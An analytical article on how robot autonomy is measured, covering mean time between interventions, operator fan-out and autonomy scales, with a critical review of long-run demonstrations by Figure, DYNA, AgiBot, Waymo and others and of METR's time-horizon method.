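### An hour at the conveyor belt

*Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, tests policies by running them for an hour without a break between tasks. In the main real-world test, a humanoid takes one object from each of two bins, waits for an open box to pass on a conveyor belt, drops both objects in, and starts again. The bins hold more than 100 objects in a heap, and every pick changes the heap.

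The test counts an intervention when the robot fails to finish a cycle within a time limit (a timeout) or when the operator stops it, for example with the emergency stop (an abort). After either event, the operator resets the robot and the run continues. The company plots tasks per hour on the horizontal axis and MTBI on the vertical axis. A fast robot that often needs help appears at the bottom right, a slow one that rarely needs help at the top left, and the best robots at the top right.

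| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | ordinary demonstrations | 19 | 46 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | play and continuous demonstrations | 79 | 95 s | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | play and continuous demonstrations | 124 | 137 s | 82.7% |

"Play" means recordings of people steering a robot with no set task. In the continuous demonstrations, people repeated the task without stopping, so the policy could learn what to do when a cycle starts from an awkward state. Changing the data alone quadrupled π0.5's output and closed more than half of the gap between its original result and Habilis-β's. This is good evidence that ordinary demonstrations prepare a robot poorly for continuous work, though it comes from one task and from a company testing its own product.

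The best policy still needed about 26 interventions an hour, or one every 2 minutes and 17 seconds, so somebody would have to stay beside the robot. The operators also shuffled the bins by hand after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. This work is not counted in the mean time between interventions (MTBI), because only timeouts and aborts count as interventions.

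A simulated version of the test shows that MTBI can fall when a robot improves. Training Habilis-β to move faster raised its output from 251 to 573 tasks per hour but reduced its MTBI from 72 to 39 seconds. The share of attempts that ended in an intervention dropped slightly, from 23.2% to 21.5%, so the robot needed help more often only because it attempted more tasks per hour. Interventions per success is therefore more useful to a buyer comparing the cost of each task, while MTBI is more useful to a supervisor who wants to know how often the robot will interrupt other work.

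The tester's time limit also affects MTBI. The three simulated tasks had limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds, so a robot that never moved would get an average MTBI of 20 seconds. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and got 20.4 seconds. Doubling the limits would have almost doubled its score.

### When should a robot ask for help?

Developers can also change the number of interventions by changing when the robot asks a person for help. *Practice Is Not Free* compared two rules. Under one, the cube arm kept trying and asked for help only when the cube was out of reach. Under the other, it also asked after two failures in a row.

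| | Ask only if the cube is out of reach | Also ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 30.9 min | 20.1 min |
| Success rate | 79% | 66% |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

Asking for help more often looks worse on every measure, but most of the difference in human time was bad luck. Of the 10.4 seconds, 7.1 went to fetching cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. Setting up the sessions took 2.5 seconds, and unnecessary calls for help after two failures took 0.8. With only five sessions, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance.

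The extra calls to a person were of little use because a reset after a failure did not give the next attempt a better chance than simply trying again. In the logs, attempts to put the cube in the tray succeeded 62% of the time straight after a failure and 60% overall. A jammed machine would be different, since trying again could fail every time or make the jam worse. A sensible rule weighs the expected gain from a reset against the person's time. When the researchers applied such a rule to the logs, it recommended no calls at any of the ten points where a call was an option.

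### What does a run without interventions prove?

If nobody intervenes, K is zero and T/K is undefined. In that case, the forest robots' developers set the MTBI to the length of the mission, so a 432-second mission with no interventions got an MTBI of 432 seconds. That value overstates what such a short mission can show.

Zero-failure testing works for hours as well as for trials. If interventions occur at random at a constant average rate and the true MTBI is M, the chance of none during a run of length T is

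$$P(K=0)=e^{-T/M}$$

If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, a robot has about a 5% chance of running without help for three times its mean time between interventions (MTBI). The 95% lower bound on the MTBI is therefore about a third of the length of a run without interventions. A 24-hour run without help supports a claim of only about 8 hours between interventions, and a claim of 24 hours would require a 72-hour run. If a person intervenes once in 24 hours, the lower bound drops to about 5 hours.

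The constant rate is a strong assumption. In the forests, interventions came in bursts, when the robot reached places where it couldn't find a path. A robot that spends 24 hours in an easy part of its job may need help within minutes of reaching a hard one. Wear also makes failures more common as the months pass. Testers can add up the hours of several robots, but running 72 robots for one hour each would not test what happens when a battery runs out.

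### How many robots can one person look after?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Combined with the time each bout of help takes, this gives the number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{time without attention}+\text{help time}}{\text{help time}}$$

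If a robot needs 2 minutes of help after every 30 minutes of work, one operator can cover at most (30 + 2) / 2 = 16 robots, with 15 working while one gets help.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula assumes no robot ever has to wait and the operator is never idle when one needs help. In practice, two robots will often get stuck at once. If working and help times follow exponential distributions with the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that, with 16 robots, a stuck robot waits an average of 5.4 minutes for help that takes an average of 2 minutes, and only about 13 robots are working at a time. With 10 robots, the average wait is less than 2 minutes, and the operator is free about 40% of the time.

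Real operators also fail to notice that a robot has stopped. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including all kinds of waiting cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of unnoticed problems. Even for highly automated drones that need attention only in exceptional cases, the number fell by 36%. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots a person can handle, partly because people misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone.

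*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found the opposite in simulation, where the largest workable team was always at least as big as the formula predicted. An algorithm chose the order in which the operator dealt with the robots, which probably avoided some of the mistakes people make. Until such scheduling has worked with real supervisors, a company should plan for fewer than 16.

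### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long wanted to reduce autonomy to a single grade. *Autonomy Measures for Robots* (Huang, Messina and colleagues, 2004) describes a working group, including NIST, that set out to do this for unmanned vehicles. The paper notes that an army general might want only a number from 1 to 10, whereas a test engineer needs to know which missions and surroundings a vehicle can handle. The group's scheme covers task complexity, environmental difficulty and the amount of human interaction. These dimensions are sensible but hard to score. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* objects that the scheme has no standard way to break a mission into tasks and no common scoring scale, so the results depend on the assessor's judgment.

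A simpler scale uses only the time between interventions. No-Till Farmer's *Know What You Want When It Comes to Autonomy* attributes it to Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell. Chowdhary and Driggs-Campbell were at the University of Illinois, and Chowdhary and Soman had founded the company EarthSense. A slide in Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues' *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots* gives the times for levels 1 to 4, and No-Till Farmer gives the one for level 5:

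| Level | What people still do | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steer the robot throughout | – |
| 1 | Stay within sight of the robot | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Stay nearby, but can do other work | 1 hour |
| 3 | Oversee many robots at once | 8 hours |
| 4 | Supervise without being on site | 3 days |
| 5 | Little, as the robots adapt and improve by themselves | More than 3 days |

The forklift, at 12 minutes, would be at level 1. The humanoid at the conveyor belt would not reach level 1. A robot would need to go nine days without an intervention to show with 95% confidence that it had reached the three-day threshold for level 4.

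The upper levels also depend on more than the robot's policy. At level 3, people still visit the field to swap batteries and make repairs, while at level 4 the robots return to a base station that replaces their batteries, and equipment on site handles minor repairs. The scale therefore starts to measure self-sufficiency near the top, although even level 5 allows a person to come and fix something every few days.

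Knuhtsen and colleagues instead grade general-purpose robots by what they can do in commercially viable work: scripted motion (level 0), picking and placing varied items (1), moving through open environments (2), low-skill handling (3) and delicate tasks that require a sense of force (4). They mention a Japanese factory where robots build another robot every 80 seconds with the lights off. The factory is at level 0 because every movement is programmed. On the agricultural scale, it could be at level 3 or above if people rarely have to step in.

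Neither scale is wrong, but "level 3 autonomy" means very little without the name of the scale. Even then, a level based on time alone is the same for a robot that spends eight hours driving up and down an empty field and one that spends them clearing cluttered kitchens. It also doesn't measure how much work the robot did or how long each intervention took.

### How to improve a score without improving the robot

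All of these measures can mislead when they appear alone. Olsen and Goodrich noted that people can leave a robot alone for longer if it simply moves more slowly, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Other shortcuts are just as easy:

| Measure | Ways to inflate it | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | Choose easy objects; count tasks that a person finished | The mix of tasks, and those the robot refused or handed over |
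| MTBI | Slow the robot down; allow more time before a timeout | Tasks per hour and time limits |
| Interventions per success | Take over once for ten minutes instead of helping ten times | The length of each intervention |
| Human time per success | Leave out people who watch, refill bins or steer remotely | Everyone involved, on site or elsewhere |
| Availability | Leave out charging and planned repairs | Idle time by cause |
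| Robots per operator | Ignore robots waiting for help | Waiting times and total output |

Honest researchers can also get different results from the same run if they count interventions or calculate MTBI differently. The forest team merged all commands within ten seconds into one intervention, because some operators gave several short commands where others gave one long one. It then calculated MTBI as the average length of the stretches the robot walked by itself. In one 576-second mission, two interventions left three such stretches, which averaged 176 seconds. The formula T/K would have given 288 seconds.

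MTBI also depends on who supervises the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let each intervene once per tunnel. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The most experienced group had only five people, but the effect is large enough to worry about, because a company could raise its robot's MTBI by switching to a more patient supervisor.

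Most of these problems would disappear if developers published a log of the whole run. He and colleagues recommend recording when each intervention started, how long it lasted, why it was necessary, what the person did and whether the robot then carried on by itself. They also recommend reporting how often a fault returned after the robot had apparently recovered, which would reveal whether a robot keeps restarting instead of solving the problem. The log should also show whether the clock kept running while people helped. The cube arm's clock stopped, so its robot time excludes that time. A buyer could then recalculate every measure using one set of rules and compare robots from different makers.

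## What do long runs and real deployments show?

Companies rarely publish a log like that. They publish livestreams and press releases, and sometimes a customer confirms some of their claims. Readers have to work out from these what the company counted as a failure and whether anyone else checked the results.

### Figure's 200 hours of parcels

In May 2026, Figure began streaming a humanoid robot at work at a conveyor belt. The robot had to find the barcode on each small parcel and place the parcel on the belt with the barcode facing down. Figure had planned an eight-hour shift but kept extending it. According to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, the run lasted 200 hours, and the robots handled 249,560 parcels.

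Other reports give much lower counts because they date from earlier in the run. Fox News reported more than 28,000 parcels after 24 hours, and techAU reported more than 80,000 after 64 hours. The techAU count averages 1,250 parcels an hour, consistent with the final average of 1,248.

The run took place at Figure's headquarters in San Jose, as Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports, although some coverage presented it as warehouse work. The belt led back to the chute that fed the robot, so the same parcels kept returning. The total of 249,560 therefore counts every time a robot handled a parcel, including repeats. If the loop held 500 parcels, each would have gone past about 500 times.

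Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures". He evidently meant that the work never stopped, because viewers saw the robots drop parcels. The roboticist Ayanna Howard also noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a parcel knocked off the belt. Her observations contradict techAU's statement that every parcel left the station correctly placed. In a real sorting centre, the scanner could not read those barcodes, so somebody would have to deal with the parcels. If only 1% faced the wrong way, that would be about 12 parcels an hour.

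The number of robots is also unclear. One worked at a time while the others charged. A battery lasts about four hours, so the run needed roughly 50 handovers. heise online reports three robots, named Bob, Jim and Rose. Fox News also reports three, but names them Bob, Frank and Gary, and techAU names four. Figure may have swapped name tags between robots, or it may have used up to five robots.

The number matters because, according to Adcock, a Figure robot with a hardware or software problem can walk off for maintenance while another takes its place. The station could then keep running for 200 hours even if staff were repairing robots out of view. If nobody helped, the run supports a claim of about 67 hours between interventions for the whole station, but not for any single robot.

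Viewers could tell that Figure had not cut the footage or picked the best hour, but not whether a person was controlling the robot. Adcock denied that anyone was. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* notes that the results come from the company's own stream.

Figure could easily have published more, including the number of automatic resets during the 200 hours. Figure AI's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, which describes an earlier version of the parcel task, counts time lost to resets when measuring output. It reports that speeding up the robot's movements by more than 50% made them so imprecise that the system needed frequent resets. The reset count for the 200 hours would show how close the robots came to that limit.

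### A ten-hour contest with an intern

Figure also raced its robots against a person for ten hours. heise online reports that an intern won by 12,924 parcels to 12,732. InfoCity's *Человекоподобные роботы Figure AI отработали более суток в режиме непрерывной автономности* (2026) gives the score as 12,926 to 12,757 and describes a team of interns. Both report that the robots averaged 2.83 seconds per parcel. Over ten hours, 12,732 parcels matches that average, whereas 12,757 would give 2.82 seconds, so heise online's total for the robots is probably right.

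The human side took a 30-minute lunch and two ten-minute breaks, according to InfoCity. Excluding those 50 minutes, the human side averaged about 2.55 seconds per parcel, about 11% faster than the robots. The robots nearly caught up because they took no breaks. In 24 hours at their average speed, they would handle more parcels than people would in two such shifts.

This is a big improvement on Figure's earlier hour-long video, in which Rivière and Denain estimated that the robot worked at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. The two set-ups may have used parcels of different sizes and types, so the robot itself may not be four times faster. But speed no longer looks like the main obstacle to using humanoids for this job.

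### Napkins, espresso and customers' orders

DYNA Robotics had reported a 24-hour run a year earlier. Two fixed arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports more than 700 napkins, a success rate above 99.4% and no human intervention. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) gives more than 850 for what appears to be the same run. At that success rate, either total means about four or five failures.

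The reports also give the arms' speed as 60% of a human's, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. At 700 to 850 napkins in 24 hours, the arms took 102 to 123 seconds per napkin, so a person would need 61 to 74 seconds. That seems slow for four folds, even to a restaurant's standard. The person in the comparison may have worked very carefully, or the arms may have lost time recovering from mistakes. For a buyer, the rate of 30 to 35 napkins an hour is the more useful figure.

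SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the run as an internal test, so the evidence for it comes from DYNA itself. Hotels and laundries have since started using the company's robots, which run for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. These customers would notice badly folded laundry, so their continued use of the robots is a useful check on quality, but it doesn't show how often someone has to help.

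In Physical Intelligence's best-known long run, a robot made drinks at an espresso machine. The paper *π\*0.6* (2025) reports that it ran for 13 hours without stopping. The company's announcement of the same name says the robot worked from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., or 18 hours. The difference may come from how breaks were counted, and 13 hours is the safer figure.

Physical Intelligence attributes earlier failures to small errors that build up, each taking the robot further from what its demonstrations covered. It therefore had the robot practise, and when the robot went wrong, people took over remotely and showed it how to recover. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until the drink was ready, and the policy learned to favour movements that reduced that number.

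This second network helps find the real cause of a failure. If the robot cannot fit the filter holder into the machine, it may have picked the holder up at the wrong angle half a minute earlier. Practice more than doubled the number of drinks per hour and the success rate, which ended up above 90%. Up to one attempt in ten could still fail, so "13 hours straight" must mean that the robot kept working, though some of the drinks may have been bad. The announcement doesn't say how many drinks the robot made that day.

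The same announcement shows the robot assembling and labelling 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. Even if every attempt succeeded, 59 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 5%.

The robots that Ultra and Weave run for customers needed more human help than DYNA's arms did in their 24-hour run, but they were handling whatever customers had ordered or worn. Ultra uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack online orders in warehouses, and Physical Intelligence shows an Ultra robot working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. In an eight-hour shift, the remaining 3.6% would be about 17 minutes of remote control. Weave's laundry robots also have remote operators, who intervened half as often per load after Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the model's pretraining.

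### AgiBot's day in a shop

In November 2026 the Chinese maker AgiBot tried something much less predictable. It put six of its G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, from the lunchtime rush through the night to breakfast, and streamed the result. NDTV gives a total of 1,730 tasks:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering items | 369 |
| Inspecting and restocking shelves | 277 |
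| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greetings make up 39% of the total. Without them, each robot completed about seven tasks an hour.

Four of the robots did adequately and two failed. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route. It did not try to pick the bin up, but left its route and then the shop, and never returned to its position. The robot in charge of the shelves kept working but was too slow to keep up with what customers bought.

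The total of 1,730 doesn't show either failure, because a robot that wanders off just stops adding to it. A buyer would need to know how many tables needed cleaning and how many shelves were empty. NDTV also doesn't report how much help the other four robots had, so "adequate" could mean anywhere from no calls to a technician to a few.

Figure's loop left out problems like the full bin. The work gradually fills a bin, and somebody has to notice that the job has changed. A belt that brings the same parcels round again doesn't create this kind of problem. The 200 hours at the belt are therefore very little evidence that Figure's robots would have succeeded in the shop, though the contrast doesn't prove that they would have failed, because the two companies' robots also differ.

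### Long walks

Some endurance tests involve only walking. In November 2025 AgiBot's A2 humanoid walked 106 kilometres from Suzhou to Shanghai over about three days, which Guinness World Records recognised as the longest journey on foot by a humanoid. Such a walk tests the joints, cooling and balance. Figure's treadmill test is narrower because the surface never changes, whereas a real road has slopes and kerbs.

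Long walking tests are worth doing because a robot whose motors overheat after an hour would be unfit for almost any job. But during these tests the robot touches nothing with its hands and makes few decisions. The distances are also less impressive compared with ordinary factory work. Figure estimates that its robots walked more than 200 miles (320 kilometres) while loading parts at a BMW plant, three times as far as the record walk.

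### Figure's year at BMW

At a plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. It had two seconds to place parts to within five millimetres.

Early accounts of this work conflicted. In February 2025 Adcock wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Del Rey (2025) asked BMW about this for *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI exaggerating…?*, a spokesperson replied that only one Figure robot worked there at any given time, practising a single task outside production hours. The work moved to live production around March.

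The final record is better supported. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts, and BMW Group gives nearly the same numbers. BMW's confirmation is valuable because it had contradicted Figure AI's earlier claims.

The robot also worked less than the headlines suggest. BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday over ten months, but 1,250 hours fill only 125 such shifts, or about six months. Each loading cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles. That is an average of one every 150 seconds, while the line required a cycle time of 84 seconds. Either the robot spent much of its time waiting, it was often slower than required, or the 1,250 hours include practice.

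Figure says it tracked cycle time, the share of cycles with all three parts placed correctly, and interventions per shift. For the last two, it reports only its targets, which were above 99% and zero. Even at 99%, the robot would have misplaced at least one part in about 300 of the 30,000 cycles. BMW's statement doesn't include an intervention count either. The world's best-documented humanoid deployment therefore provides good evidence of the robot's output but almost no evidence of its autonomy.

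Figure is more open about the hardware. The forearm failed most often because it packs many moving parts and electronics into a small, hot space. People made the repairs, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03. The problem emerged over months of daily work, and a 24-hour demonstration would probably not have revealed it.

Figure 03 has since started a more varied job at the same plant. According to Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* says the robot has to adjust each time because parts may be shifted, turned or partly hidden under others, and that it also has to pull the heavy trolley. Figure calls this a first demonstration and gives no hours or success rates. Data on human interventions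 in this job would be much more informative than the same data from the previous one.

Other makers' records have similar gaps. Asked about Figure's parcel stream, Agility Robotics cofounder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," referring to Agility's Digit robots at companies such as Amazon and GXO. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 crates at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, which took well over a year. Figure's robots handled two and a half times as many parcels in eight days, but Digit was doing work that GXO needed done and was paying for. For a buyer, Agility's smaller number is therefore the better evidence, though it would be stronger if Agility also reported the hours Digit worked and how often people had to intervene.

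### What robotaxis have taught about measurement

Driverless taxis have a far longer operating record than any humanoid robot. They do only one job, but work among strangers whose behavior is unpredictable. The US road safety regulator requires operators to report crashes, so outsiders can check the number of crashes.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis and chose the human benchmark, but the benchmark would have to overstate the human crash rate more than fivefold to reverse the result.

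Even this distance is barely enough to measure the rarest events. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the same zero-failure test, the required distance is three divided by that rate, or 275 million miles.

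A car can be very safe and still depend on people, so crash rates alone don't measure autonomy. Robotaxis request help from remote staff when their software can't confidently choose what to do. The staff usually answer a question or suggest a route, and the car continues to steer itself. In November 2023 CNBC reported that cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, had a remote session every four to five miles, or every 16 to 20 minutes at an average of 15 miles an hour. Passengers would not have noticed these sessions. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that people were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that the cars often requested help early and resolved the problem before anyone looked.

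For years the most quoted measure of driverless cars was miles per disengagement. California required companies that tested with a safety driver to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software failed or the driver had to take control for safety, and journalists ranked the companies by their rates. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu had a better rate than Waymo. Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or about one every 13,000.

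That ranking was nearly worthless. Baidu had only six events, so the 95% interval for its result runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, which includes Waymo's result. The companies also drove on different roads, and each decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company could improve its number by testing on quiet streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which is dangerous. The reports also covered only testing, so they left out paid driverless rides. Ranking humanoids by mean time between interventions will have the same problems.

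Waymo's freeway pause shows that a system with a good average record can still fail in particular situations. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept operating on city streets.

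Freeway closures are rare, so failing to handle them has almost no effect on a crash rate over 270 million miles. When one human driver misreads a closure, other drivers won't necessarily make the same mistake, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault can affect every car that meets the same situation. Buyers of a thousand identical humanoids would face this risk too, because the robots could all stop on the same day even if their average failure rate were low.

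### One task for a long time, or varied work

How much a record proves depends largely on who decided what the robots would face:

| Record | Length | Who decided what the robots would face | What is known about human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's parcels | 200 hours | Figure | None, according to Figure |
| DYNA's napkins | 24 hours | DYNA | None, according to DYNA |
| AgiBot's shop | 24 hours | AgiBot and its customers | Amount unknown; two of six robots failed |
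| Ultra's order packing | One shift | Ultra's customers | Remote help for 3.6% of the time |
| Figure at BMW | 1,250 hours | BMW | Only the target, zero per shift |
| Waymo | 270 million miles | Everyone on the road, in areas Waymo chose | Remote staff available; crashes reported by law |

Only two records come with a claim of no human help, and both are from companies that chose the objects, the room and the task. We would expect this even if all the companies were equally honest and their robots equally good, because a company can remove most surprises from its own building.

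More hours at the same belt add little information about surprises. Suppose a shop has 100 kinds of unusual event, such as a full bin, a broken jar or a child asleep in front of the freezer, and each happens once in 100 days on average. Something unusual happens about once a day. A 24-hour test would probably include only one or two of the 100 kinds, and a robot could pass because those happened to be ones it could handle. Testers would have to wait about 300 days for a 95% chance of seeing any particular kind.

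Testers could get the same 300 days by putting robots in 100 shops for three days each, if the events are equally common in every shop. Testing a robot for varied work requires many places. Testing its hardware for wear means running the same machines for a long time, because a forearm that fails after 800 hours will not fail in a three-day trial. Testers without access to 100 shops can cause the unusual events themselves, by filling the bin or jamming the belt without warning the robot's developers. Figure could have done this during its eight-day run, and an hour of it would have been better evidence of readiness for a real warehouse than the last hundred hours of undisturbed sorting.

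## Is there a trend line for robots like the one for software agents?

There is no chart of progress in robots as good as the one for software agents made by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. METR repeats the same test on successive systems, which is necessary to measure a rate of progress, and its chart is among the best known in AI. A robot deployment record describes one system at one time. Even two records from the same company, such as Figure's parcel videos, don't give a rate of progress if the set-up may have changed.

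### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI model attempt every task about six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

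$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which equals 2^(α/β).

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper, found roughly the same ratio.

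Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a task length of only 18 seconds. This is an extrapolation, and METR (2026) warns that measuring a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The problem matters for robots because warehouse picking already demands more than 99% success.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the values:

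| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average. The original paper found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so growth has probably sped up. But the estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same.

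The latest values are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

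In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

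### A long run is not a long task

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can do, based on how long the task takes a person. People often think it measures how long the system can run unattended, a reading METR rejects. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

Repetition doesn't make a task longer either. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

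By that rule, Figure's 200 hours of parcel sorting count as a task of less than three seconds, repeated 249,560 times. The run is good evidence of endurance, but it did not test whether the robots could complete a task that takes a person ten minutes.

### Tesla's slower line

In July 2025 METR reported that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks on a computer screen were much shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was doubling only about once every 20 months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows more than 32,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

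METR used a different method for the cars because it had no scores for individual drives. It started with the average distance between disengagements on Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

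METR then assumed that disengagements occur at a constant rate, as in the earlier calculation for runs without interventions. If they are M minutes apart on average, the chance of driving without one falls to 50% after M ln 2 minutes, or about 0.69M. A car that averaged 50 city miles, or 100 minutes, between disengagements would have a horizon of 69 minutes.

Tesla's trend line therefore shows mean time between interventions (MTBI), converted to another unit. By METR's rule, a two-hour drive is arguably many short tasks in a row. But the rate is still meaningful, since 0.6 doublings a year means that disengagements per hour of driving fell by about a third annually.

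The data are poor, though. Drivers chose whether to report, and METR notes that they may have used the system only where they expected it to work well. If drivers tried harder roads as the system improved, the figures would understate its progress. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data, so the trend line tracks only Tesla rather than the best driverless cars. It doesn't cover software released since July 2025.

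Part of the gap between cars and software may arise because cars are measured on real roads and software agents on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can readily train on them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies, and recent figures support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. That puts their 50% horizon at two or three hours, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier.

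Judging by the same figures, agents also seem to be improving much faster at real software work than Tesla's cars are at driving. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. In October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so their horizon had more than doubled in seven months.

METR's comparison also included RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Any time horizon from RLBench is provisional for two reasons. METR assumed that a person would take as long as the recorded demonstrations, but a person working by hand may be much faster than the arm. METR also says it would need success rates for individual RLBench tasks to check whether longer tasks are harder.

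No one seems to have published a time horizon for robots in the physical world. The closest thing is METR's remark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a "real-world coffee-making time horizon" of about two minutes, but METR gave no method or error range.

### From step errors to task length

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a simple explanation of why horizons might grow exponentially. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The length at which this equals a chosen success rate q is

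$$n=\frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

For 50% success, n is about 0.69/ε:

| Error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

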